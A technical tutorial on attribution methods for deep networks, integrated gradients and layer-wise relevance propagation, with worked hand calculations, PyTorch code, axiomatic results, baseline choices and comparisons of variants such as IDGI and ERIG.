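# Explaining Deep Neural Networks with Python Toolkits: Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Integrated Gradients

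## What an attribution says, and two meanings of "global"

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients (IG) are methods for explaining the output of a deep neural network. Both start from one input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and one number that the network computes from it. They divide that number among the parts of the input, giving each pixel or word a share. Sebastian Bach and colleagues published LRP in 2015, and Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published IG in 2017. Several free Python libraries, including Captum, iNNvestigate, Zennit and Skater, now offer one or both methods.

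People use such explanations mainly to check what a model relies on. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of medical diagnosis from tissue images, which often contain artefacts of poor image quality or careless annotation that are unrelated to the disease. With little training data, a model may learn to use these artefacts, and its accuracy on similar images will not reveal the fault. An explanation might reveal it by showing that the diagnosis depends heavily on an artefact.

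A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input features (for an image, the brightness of each pixel), and each later layer receives the outputs of the layer before it. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Training sets the weights and biases. LRP and IG are applied after training and don't change them. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Without a nonlinear function, the layers would reduce to a single linear formula, and we could judge each feature's importance from its coefficient.

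In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Samek and colleagues treat the logit as the amount of evidence for or against a class. Sarpong and Commey (2026) also take the logit as the quantity to explain in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A practical reason to prefer the logit is that the probability of "cat" rises when the score for "dog" falls, so dividing the probability among the inputs mixes evidence for one class with evidence against its rivals.

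### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two input features, two hidden neurons and one output. All its biases are zero.

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(3·x1 − x2)
y  = 2·h1 − h2
```

At the input x = (1, 2), the first neuron gives h1 = 3, the second gives h2 = 3 − 2 = 1, and the output is y = 6 − 1 = 5. An explanation has to divide this 5 between x1 and x2.

The obvious tool is the gradient, the list of the output's derivatives with respect to each feature. Each derivative measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. *Explainable AI techniques*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, gives the example of a network that takes the 784 pixel values of an image and returns a score for the presence of the digit 0. For a given image, the gradient shows which pixels would change the score most if their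 values changed slightly.

In the small network, both hidden neurons are active at (1, 2), so each ReLU passes its argument through unchanged, and y = 2·(x1 + x2) − (3·x1 − x2) = −x1 + 3·x2. The gradient is therefore (−1, 3). Raising x1 from 1 to 1.01 lowers the output from 5 to 4.99.

An attribution divides one output of the model among the input features, giving each feature a score for how much it contributed. A gradient does not do this, because it only lists the rates at which the output changes with each feature. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution, for an input with N features and a chosen output neuron, as a list of N numbers, one per feature. The list depends on the chosen neuron, so the same photograph has one set of attributions for "cat" and another for "dog".

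The simplest way to get from rates to contributions is to multiply each feature's value by its derivative, a method that goes by the name gradient × input. Here it gives (1 × −1, 2 × 3) = (−1, 6), and the two attributions sum to 5, the whole of the output. In PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks, the computation looks like this:

```python
import torch

def f(x):
    h1 = torch.relu(x[0] + x[1])
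    h2 = torch.relu(3 * x[0] - x[1])
    return 2 * h1 - h2

x = torch.tensor([1.0, 2.0], requires_grad=True)
y = f(x)
y.backward()                  # fills x.grad with the gradient

print(y.item())               # 5.0
print(x.grad)                 # tensor([-1.,  3.])
print(x.grad * x.detach())    # tensor([-1.,  6.])
```

A printed list of attributions is enough for two features. An input image for VGG-16, an image classifier, has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, which is too many to read as a list. Users therefore display the attributions as a heatmap, arranged in the shape of the image and usually coloured red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it.

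An attribution of 6 is also relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of features, such as a black image. Gradient × input implicitly uses a baseline of zero, because it multiplies each derivative by the feature's distance from zero. Other common choices are the average of the training data, a random training example or a blurred copy of the image.

The choice of baseline can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), both features change equally and play the same role in the product, so each gets one half. Against the baseline (1, 0), only x2 changes, so x2 gets the whole 1 and x1 gets nothing. Both attributions are correct, since each explains the same prediction relative to a different baseline.

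Ideally, attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, whatever the baseline. This property is called completeness. Gradient × input is complete on the small network, where the output at (0, 0) is 0 and the attributions sum to 5. The network is not linear. At (1, 4) its second neuron is off, so the formula becomes y = 2·x1 + 2·x2 and the gradient changes to (2, 2), but the attributions, (2, 8), still sum to the output, 10. The sum still matches because the network has no biases, so wherever the same neurons stay active, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs with no constant term. Sarpong and Commey's claim that gradient × input is complete only for linear models is therefore too strict.

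One bias is enough to break completeness. If h1 becomes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the output at (1, 2) drops to 3 and the baseline output remains 0, but the gradient at (1, 2) is still (−1, 3) and the attributions still sum to 5. Most networks used in practice have biases, so gradient × input does not guarantee completeness for them.

It is still a sensible point of reference. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider every method that satisfies completeness, gives zero to features with no influence on the model, and gives a sum of models the sum of their attributions. They prove that for a smooth model, any such method returns the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model cannot make the attributions jump, the model's curvature limits the remainder. For a linear model, the remainder is zero and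 all the methods agree.

Setting x1 to zero lowers the output from 5 to 4, although its attribution of −1 suggests that removing it would raise the output. As x1 decreases from 1, the output first rises, as the gradient predicts, and reaches 5.33 at x1 = 2/3. There the second neuron switches off, and the output falls as x1 decreases further. Gradient × input extends the slope at (1, 2) all the way to x1 = 0, so it doesn't account for this change in slope. Its attributions have the correct sum in this network, but each one does not necessarily equal the effect of removing its feature.

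### Two senses of "global"

Researchers classify explanation methods as "local" or "global", but they use these terms in two largely unrelated ways.

The more common use of "global" concerns scope. In *Model evaluation in the land of deep learning*, the slides of a talk, Choudhary (2018), the developer who started Skater, defines a global interpretation as one based on the complete dataset and a local interpretation as one that concerns a single prediction. Samek and colleagues illustrate the local kind with a network that predicts the strength of concrete. The explanation attributes one sample's low predicted strength to a low share of cement and a young age, partly offset by a large amount of blast furnace slag. This explanation applies only to that sample. Their example of a global method is a search for the input that maximizes the network's output. It yields a prototype of what the network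 responds to, but is little help in explaining why a particular borderline case came out as it did.

Ancona and colleagues use "global" and "local" differently. They call an attribution global if it describes the effect of a feature on the output relative to a baseline, and local if it describes how the output responds to an infinitesimally small change around the actual input. Both kinds can concern a single prediction.

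Ancona and colleagues explain this with a linear model of an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums put into two investments. The local attributions are the slopes, 1.05 and 10. They show that the next dollar should go into the second investment, where it adds nearly ten times as much capital. Now suppose the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, which gives a final capital of $115,000. With a baseline of zero, the first investment contributed 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 and the second 10 × 1,000 = $10,000. (Ancona and colleagues print the second figure as 1,000, but their own total of 115,000 requires 10,000.) The first investment accounts for about 91% of the final capital, so it now ranks above the second, the reverse of the local ranking.

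Both rankings are correct, but confusing them leads to the wrong conclusion. Someone who moved money into the first investment because it "contributed most" would end up worse off. Likewise, in a network, contributions are suited to explaining the current output, while slopes are suited to changing it, as when an attacker looks for the smallest change to an image that will fool a classifier.

Other authors add to the confusion by using the words the other way round for this same kind of model. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, an article on R software, call the coefficients of a linear model its global effects because they hold for every input, and the products of coefficient and input its local explanations because they hold for only one. Taimeskhanov and Garreau likewise call an attribution of a linear model global when it does not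 depend on the input. Both pairs of authors use the term to describe scope, and in that sense they are right.

| Quantity | Sense of Ancona and colleagues | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes of the investment model: 1.05 and 10 | local | global, the same for any sums invested |
| Contributions: $105,000 and $10,000 | global | local, true of these sums only |
| Gradient of a ReLU network at one input | local | local |
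| LRP or IG attributions for one input | global | local |

The third row differs from the first because a network's slopes vary with the input. The small network's gradient is (−1, 3) at the input (1, 2), but it is (2, 2) at the input (1, 4). Even someone who knows every slope at one input therefore knows little about the slopes at another.

Only the last row matters for the toolkits. Ancona and colleagues call IG and the version of LRP they study global because both multiply some form of gradient by the input or by its distance from a baseline. Captum has adopted this usage. Its reference page for IG, *Integrated Gradients*, uses the term global attribution for the result when the `multiply_by_inputs` option is on, which is the default, and local attribution when it is off. For the investment model, IG returns the contributions with the option on and the slopes with it off. The label "local"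 fits a network less well, because IG averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and that average depends on the baseline even without the multiplication. Neither setting describes the whole model, although a newcomer might expect that from the word "global".

Choudhary uses "global" to describe scope, so the slides label both LRP and IG as local interpretation. One of their examples applies LRP to a network that reads handwritten digits with 98.6% accuracy on test images. The network misread one 6 as a 0, and Choudhary suggested from the heatmap that the round lower curve, which the two digits share, probably caused the error. This explanation is plausible for that 6, but whether the network misreads other sixes for the same reason is a global question. Answering it requires summarising the attributions of many images or fitting a simpler model to the network's predictions.

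## Computing integrated gradients: baseline, path and number of steps

Gradient × input uses only the gradient at the input itself, so it can miss a feature's effect entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a network that has one feature and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, a levelling-off called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input gives x a score of 0, even though raising x from a baseline of 0 to 2 increases the output by 1.

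Integrated gradients (IG) solves this by averaging the gradient over all the points between the baseline and the input. For feature i, the attribution is

```
IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i evaluated at x' + α·(x − x')  dα
```

Here F is the network's output, x is the input and x' is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x' + α·(x − x') moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average of the feature's derivative along that line, and the factor in front of the integral is the distance the feature covers. In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the rise in the output.

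For a real network, programs replace the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points, known as a Riemann sum:

```
IG_i ≈ (x_i − x'_i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂F/∂x_i evaluated at x' + (k/m)·(x − x'),  k = 1, …, m
```

In PyTorch this takes a few lines:

```python
import torch

def integrated_gradients(f, x, baseline, steps):
    total = torch.zeros_like(x)
    for k in range(1, steps + 1):
        point = baseline + k / steps * (x - baseline)
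        point.requires_grad_(True)
        total += torch.autograd.grad(f(point), point)[0]
    return (x - baseline) * total / steps

def saturating(x):
    return 1 - torch.relu(1 - x[0])

x, zero = torch.tensor([2.0]), torch.tensor([0.0])
print(integrated_gradients(saturating, x, zero, 5))     # tensor([0.8000])
print(integrated_gradients(saturating, x, zero, 25))    # tensor([0.9600])
```

With 5 steps, the code takes the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Only 0.4 and 0.8 lie on the slope, so the result is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 steps, 12 points lie on the slope and the result is 0.96.

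### How many steps

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) uses 200 steps for image classifiers and describes that as standard practice. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a 200-step explanation takes about 200 times as much computation as gradient × input, although a program can process many steps in one batch.

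If the attributions don't sum to the change in output, as completeness requires, Sundararajan and colleagues advise raising the number of steps. In the example, the 5-step result falls 20% short. The exact integral satisfies completeness even where gradient × input doesn't. On the small network with a bias of −1 in its first neuron, the gradient × input scores summed to more than the output of 3, while IG from the baseline (0, 0) gives −5/3 to x1 and 14/3 to x2, which sum to 3.

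The check can also pass when the individual scores are wrong. For example, suppose F = f(x1) − f(x2), where f is the saturating function. At the input (2, 2) with baseline (0, 0), the correct attributions are 1 and −1. Five steps give 0.8 and −0.8, and a single step gives 0 and 0. Each pair sums to 0, the true change in the output, because the errors cancel. A safer test is to double the number of steps and see whether any individual score changes.

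Accuracy also depends on the placement of the points. With 20 steps, the formula above gives 0.9 for the saturating function because it evaluates each gradient at the far end of its interval. Evaluating it at the midpoint gives exactly 1. Toolkits use different rules, so equal step counts don't guarantee equal accuracy.

### Why this formula and not another

Sundararajan and colleagues did not arrive at IG by comparing heatmaps. When an attribution looks wrong, the fault may lie with the model, with the altered images that a test feeds to it, or with the attribution method, and they could think of no experiment that would tell these apart. They instead listed properties, which they call axioms, that a good attribution method should have:

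- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. A companion axiom, often called dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
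- Completeness: the attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline to the input.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Gradient × input fails sensitivity, as the saturating function shows, and LRP fails implementation invariance. IG has all of these properties. It uses only the derivatives of the function, which do not depend on how the network is implemented. A feature with no effect has a derivative of zero everywhere, so its attribution is zero. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Each small move along the line changes the output by the sum, over all features, of derivative times movement, and these changes add up to the total change in the output.

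None of this reasoning needs the line to be straight. Any path γ from the baseline to the input defines a path method, which multiplies each feature's derivative by the speed at which that feature is moving:

```
A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i evaluated at γ(α) · γ_i'(α)  dα
```

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that also preserves symmetry.

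Even as originally stated, the claim about symmetry applies only to single paths. An average over several paths can also preserve symmetry. The best-known example is the Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing. It switches the features one at a time from their baseline to their input values, measures how much each switch changes the output, and averages these changes over all possible orders.

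IG and Shapley–Shubik can give very different attributions. Take F = min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), where the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x1 is the smaller value, so only x1 has a non-zero derivative and IG gives it the whole 1. Under Shapley–Shubik, the output stays at 0 until both features have switched from their baseline values to their input values, so the feature that switches last gets the whole 1. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature 1/2.

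Both answers are reasonable, since only x1 limits the output at (1, 3), but the output would still be 0 if either feature had stayed at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". They also object to Shapley–Shubik on practical grounds. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features and 10,000! possible orders, and a single order takes 10,000 calls to the network. The method also evaluates the network on inputs that take some features from the original and the rest from the baseline, and these may not resemble anything in the training data.

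Later work found faults in both uniqueness claims. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the claim about path methods to a theorem from the cost-sharing literature. That theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, and without them the claim is false.

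The problem comes from paths that reverse direction. Suppose F = x1·x2, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (0.5, 1), and the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1), then back to (0.5, 1). The output doesn't change on the first leg. The second leg adds 1 to x2's score, and the third adds −0.5 to x1's. This method satisfies all four axioms but gives x1 a negative score, even though the product never falls when x1 rises.

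Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. With it, the only methods that satisfy the axioms are averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. These include IG and Shapley–Shubik.

The claim about symmetry had a different flaw. Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that symmetry constrains the path only when two features share the same baseline value and the same input value. They constructed a rule that satisfies the symmetry axiom by following the straight line in those cases, but follows a curve in all others. They call this rule artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines.

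Lerma and Lucas also tightened the conditions for completeness by requiring that the path not run along a kink of the function, where the derivative does not exist. The simplest failure is max(x1, x2) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two features tie at every point and IG is undefined. Code still returns attributions there, but they depend on how the function is implemented. PyTorch's `torch.maximum` splits the gradient equally at a tie, which gives (0.5, 0.5), while the same function written as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 gives (0, 1).

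Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then proved uniqueness from several different starting points. Each proof needs at least one axiom beyond the common ones:

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Single paths that never double back | symmetry, independence of units |
| All baseline methods | linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, independence of units, proportionality |
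| All baseline methods | linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All baseline methods, for smooth (analytic) functions | a rule for products of powers, continuity |

Independence of units means that converting a temperature feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match, leaves the scores unchanged. Proportionality requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's derivative is larger than another's throughout, its score per unit of change is at least as large. The rule for products concerns functions such as x1¹⁰⁰·x2. From a baseline of zero, IG gives x1 a share of 100/101, since x1 enters the product 100 times, while Shapley–Shubik gives it one half.

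IG is the only method with certain properties, but that is a reason to choose it only if the user wants those properties. Proportionality makes obvious sense for investors who put money into one fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it is less natural for the features of a model. They doubt that any one attribution method is best for every purpose.

### Choosing the baseline

The axioms hold for every baseline, so they cannot help a user choose one, and the choice can reverse the result. The small network, y = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(3·x1 − x2), has an output of 5 at the input (1, 2). IG explains it differently from three baselines:

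| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 6 | 1.25 | −2.25 | −1 |

With the baseline (0, 0), the scores equal those of gradient × input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that this always happens in ReLU networks without biases. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input, and its average equals the gradient at the input. They propose removing the biases from ordinary networks so that IG needs only one gradient computation, and report that accuracy drops surprisingly little.

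With the baseline (1, 0), x1 already has its input value, so its score is 0 however much the network uses it. The factor x_i − x'_i in the formula guarantees this for any feature that equals its baseline. With the baseline (0, 3), x2 falls from 3 to 2 along the path, which lowers the output and gives x2 a negative score. The scores in the three rows explain why the output is 5 rather than 0, −1 and 6, respectively.

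Sundararajan and colleagues suggest two criteria for choosing a baseline. The output at the baseline should be close to zero, so that the attributions sum to approximately the output being explained. The baseline should also carry no signal. An image of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change could score zero for "elephant", but the attributions would then partly reflect the microscope. The first criterion suits probabilities better than logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit of zero has no special meaning.

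The usual baseline for images is black. Black pixels then always score zero, even when they matter, which Lundstrom and colleagues illustrate with a model that has to recognise a blackbird. A baseline of any other single colour, such as white, has the same problem with pixels of that colour. Lundstrom and colleagues also describe a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the results from a black and a white baseline.

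A blurred copy of the input keeps the broad colours and removes the fine detail, so it suits questions about detail and texture. However, a smooth region such as a clear sky scores close to zero because it hardly differs from its blurred version. Random noise contains no objects, and few input pixels will match it exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues accept noise as a baseline but found that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

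Gabriel Erion and colleagues objected in 2021 that black, white and other artificial images are unlike anything in the training data. Their method, expected gradients, uses many training examples as baselines and averages the IG scores:

```
EG_i(x) = average of IG_i(x, x') over baselines x' drawn from the data
```

Lundstrom and colleagues show that most of the axioms carry over. The scores now sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. For instance, averaging the (0, 0) and (0, 3) rows of the table gives 0.125 and 1.875, which sum to 2, the difference between the output of 5 and the average baseline output of 3. A black pixel now scores zero automatically only if it is black in every baseline. Averaging over baselines requires more computation, or gives a noisier estimate with fewer samples. Hesse and colleagues note that an estimate from a single sampled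 baseline no longer satisfies completeness and several other axioms.

For text, the baseline is set in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words or word fragments. Sundararajan and colleagues set all these numbers to zero, although no real word has such an embedding. They argue that this works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding can stand for a word with no importance. Using this baseline on a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they seek, they found that the network treated "how many" as evidence for a numeric answer, as expected, but also treated the name "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no answer because of an accident in the training data. For the translation network, they kept the embeddings of the markers for the start and end of the sentence and set the others to zero.

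Myana and colleagues compared twelve baselines on two image classifiers, using their own variant of IG rather than IG itself. White, random colours and average colours gave results close to black on most measures. The effects of other baselines depended on the model. Uniform noise reduced the overlap between the attributions and the object by 31% on EVA-02, a transformer, but produced the best overlap of all twelve on ResNet101, a convolutional network. A baseline that works well for one network may therefore not work well for another. It is worth running at least two, because a conclusion that holds with only one baseline applies only to comparisons with that baseline.

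### Noise along the path

IG heatmaps of photographs often look speckled, with strong scores scattered over the background. Researchers generally attribute this to the gradients of deep networks, which fluctuate sharply from one point to the next. Completeness does not prevent the speckle, because it constrains only the sum of the pixels' contributions. Where the output barely changes along the path, that sum must be close to zero, but individual pixels can still collect large positive and negative amounts. Myana and colleagues followed the output along the path for 100 photographs and found that it was flat at first, rose rapidly and then levelled off. The gradients from the two flat parts add little except noise.

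Attributions can also jump when the input hardly changes. For max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at the input (0.99, 1), although the output is 1 both times. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such jumps can occur in networks with ReLU or max functions. They also give an upper limit on how fast the attributions can change if the gradient itself changes smoothly.

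SmoothGrad, which Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, is one remedy that works without changing the formula. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages the resulting explanations. Combining it with IG multiplies the computation by the number of noisy copies.

Other methods change the path. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred version of the input and gradually sharpens it, so it needs no separate baseline image. In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Andrei Kapishnikov and colleagues proposed a path that adapts to the network. At each step, Guided IG changes only the features with the smallest derivatives, which keeps the path away from regions with steep gradients for as long as possible. It integrates the gradients along this path instead of a straight line. The method can preserve symmetry, since two interchangeable features get equal scores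 if their values stay equal along the whole path. But each point depends on the one before, so a program cannot process the steps in one batch.

The newest variants keep the straight line and change how each step's credit is divided. Myana and colleagues write the attribution as a sum over steps, in which the output's change at step k is split among the features by weights w_i:

```
A_i = Σ_k  w_i · [ F(point k) − F(point k−1) ]

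IG:    w_i proportional to g_i · (x_i − x'_i)
IDGI:  w_i = g_i² / Σ_j g_j²
ERIG:  w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)
```

Here g_i is the feature's derivative at that step. IDGI (important direction gradient integration), which Ruo Yang, Binghui Wang and Mustafa Bilgic published in 2023, uses squared derivatives, so steps where the output doesn't change contribute nothing to any feature. ERIG, the entropy-regularised method of Myana and colleagues, makes the weights as even as possible while keeping the weighted average of the squared derivatives above a threshold. The formula with exponentials is the solution to that problem. A small τ concentrates the credit on the features with the largest derivatives, and raising it spreads the credit more evenly. Myana and colleagues chose τ = 3 after trying values from 0.001 to 1,000.

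Myana and colleagues tested all of these on six image classifiers. Their results for ResNet101 are typical in some respects:

| Method | Insertion score (higher is better) | Overlap with the object (higher is better) | Largest shift (lower is better) | Relative shift (lower is better) | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.395 | 0.078 | 0.687 | 30.3 | 1.6 ms |
| Blur IG | 0.310 | 0.064 | 0.175 | 12.5 | 9.4 ms |
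| Guided IG | 0.381 | 0.045 | 0.372 | 88.4 | 31.7 ms |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 18.7 | 1.9 ms |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.162 | 0.00009 | 1.1 | 2.0 ms |

The insertion score measures how quickly the model's confidence recovers as pixels reappear in order of their attributions. The largest shift is the biggest change in the attributions across 50 small random changes to the image. The relative shift adjusts this for the size of the attributions and of the image change.

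Guided IG's largest shift was smaller than IG's on all six models. But it did worse than IG on all six in the reverse of the insertion test, where removing the highest-scoring pixels should quickly lower the model's confidence. On every model, IDGI beat IG on insertion but overlapped less with the object. ERIG led the best competing method by an average of only 0.44% on tests of this kind. Across eleven models, Myana and colleagues report an average gain over the next-best method of about 24% in overlap with the object and about 47-fold in stability.

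ERIG's gain in stability calls for some caution because its maps become more uniform as τ grows, and a map that gave every pixel the same score would be perfectly stable but useless. On the relative measure, ERIG's lead over the next-best method on the six classifiers shrinks to between 1.4-fold and 13-fold.

IDGI and ERIG also fail to satisfy some of the axioms. On the small network with baseline (0, 0), the gradient is (−1, 3) along the whole path. IG gives (−1, 6), IDGI gives (0.5, 4.5) and ERIG with τ = 3 gives about (0.32, 4.68). All three sum to 5, but IDGI and ERIG no longer show that x1 lowers the output, because squaring the derivative removes its sign. Either method can still give a negative score, but only if the output falls somewhere along the path. Myana and colleagues tested a version of ERIG that restores the sign. Its overlap with the object improved on all six classifiers,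 but its insertion scores and stability got worse. Its scores also no longer sum to the change in output. On the small network they are −0.32 and 4.68, which sum to about 4.35 instead of 5.

ERIG breaks the dummy axiom as well. The exponential of zero is 1, so even a feature with no effect gets a positive weight. If the small network had a third input that it ignored, ERIG would give that input a score of about 0.22. On the other hand, IDGI and ERIG drop the factor x_i − x'_i, so a black pixel can get a nonzero score even when the baseline is black.

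One of these variants may work better for ranking pixels or finding the object in a picture. IG is the better choice for measuring how much each feature raised or lowered the output, and taking more steps or averaging over several baselines can reduce the noise.

### Settings to record

Two people can apply IG to the same network and the same image and get different scores. Anyone who reports an attribution should therefore give these settings with it:

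- The output that the attribution explains: which class, and whether its logit or its probability.
- The baseline, in the form in which the network receives it. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour before the image enters the network, and an array of zeros is then a greyish image and not a black one. For sampled baselines, the record should include the dataset, the number of samples and the random seed.
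- The path or variant, with any parameters such as τ.
- The number of steps, the rule for placing the points, and the remaining gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output.
- Whether the scores include the factor x_i − x'_i, which Captum's `multiply_by_inputs` option controls.
- The way of combining scores for display. IG gives a separate score to each colour channel of a pixel and to each number in a word's embedding. Adding them up preserves completeness, but taking absolute values first does not.

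## Computing layer-wise relevance propagation: choosing the rules

LRP works through a network one layer at a time, whereas IG ignores how the layers are arranged. LRP treats the output as a quantity of relevance and passes it backwards to the input features, whose relevance scores are the attributions. It needs no baseline or path, but the user has to choose a propagation rule, which is the formula for dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs.

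### Constraints and messages

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) defined LRP as a set of constraints, without prescribing a specific formula. The main constraint is conservation, which requires the relevances in every layer to sum to the output. To guarantee this, they describe the backward pass in terms of messages. The message R_(i←k) is the relevance that neuron k sends to neuron i, one of its inputs.

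```
R_k = Σ_i R_(i←k)     neuron k sends out all the relevance it has
R_i = Σ_k R_(i←k)     neuron i has the sum of what it receives
```

Summing the first equation over all k gives the same double sum as summing the second over all i, so neighbouring layers have the same total relevance. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, where all the current that enters a junction also leaves it.

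Many formulas satisfy these constraints, including some bad ones. In the small network, the hidden neurons h1 and h2 have activations of 3 and 1 at the input (1, 2), and they contribute 2·3 = 6 and −1·1 = −1 to the output of 5. A rule that divides the 5 in proportion to the absolute sizes of these contributions assigns 4.29 to h1 and 0.71 to h2. The scores sum to 5, but h2 has a positive score even though it lowers the output. Bach and colleagues use a rule of this kind to show that conservation alone does not make an explanation meaningful.

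Their basic rule keeps the signs. On the forward pass, neuron i contributes a_i·w_ik to neuron k, where a_i is its activation and w_ik is the weight of the connection. On the backward pass, it gets relevance in proportion to that contribution:

```
R_(i←k) = (a_i·w_ik / z_k) · R_k     with z_k = Σ_j a_j·w_jk + b_k
```

Here b_k is the bias. Later papers call this rule LRP-0. On the small network it gives:

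```
output (5):  h1 gets  6/5 · 5 = 6        h2 gets −1/5 · 5 = −1
h1 (6):      x1 gets  1/3 · 6 = 2        x2 gets  2/3 · 6 = 4
h2 (−1):     x1 gets  3/1 · (−1) = −3    x2 gets −2/1 · (−1) = 2
total:       x1 = −1                     x2 = 6
```

The hidden relevances (6, −1) and the input relevances (−1, 6) both sum to 5. Feature x1 raises h2, which lowers the output, so x1 gets a negative message from h2. Feature x2 gets a positive message from h2 because it lowers h2.

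Biases complicate conservation. If h1 becomes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the output is 3 and the hidden relevances are 4 and −1. The contributions to h1 are 1, 2 and the bias of −1, which sum to 2. The rule assigns 2 to x1, 4 to x2 and −2 to the bias. The input scores are again (−1, 6), which sum to 5 instead of 3. Alternatively, leaving the bias out of z_k divides all the relevance between the inputs, and the scores become −5/3 and 14/3, which sum to 3. IG gives the same two scores from the baseline (0, 0), but the two methods do not generally agree for deeper networks.

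### The other rules

At h2, contributions of 3 and −2 sum to only 1, so the basic rule passes on 300% and −200% of the neuron's relevance. Contributions of 100 and −99 would give 10,000% and −9,900%. Large messages of opposite sign make a heatmap noisy, and most of the other rules limit them. Each line below gives the share of R_k that goes to input i. A superscript plus keeps only positive values, a superscript minus keeps only negative values, and both replace the rest with zero.

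```
ε rule:      a_i·w_ik / (z_k + ε·sign(z_k))
γ rule:      a_i·(w_ik + γ·w_ik⁺) / Σ_j a_j·(w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺)
αβ rule:     α·(a_i·w_ik)⁺ / Σ_j (a_j·w_jk)⁺  −  β·(a_i·w_ik)⁻ / Σ_j (a_j·w_jk)⁻
pixel rule:  q_ik / Σ_j q_jk   with q_ik = x_i·w_ik − low_i·w_ik⁺ − high_i·w_ik⁻
```

The ε rule makes the denominator larger, so some relevance disappears at every neuron. Neurons whose contributions nearly cancel lose the largest fraction. With ε = 1, h1 loses a quarter of its relevance and h2 loses half. A very small ε only prevents division by zero.

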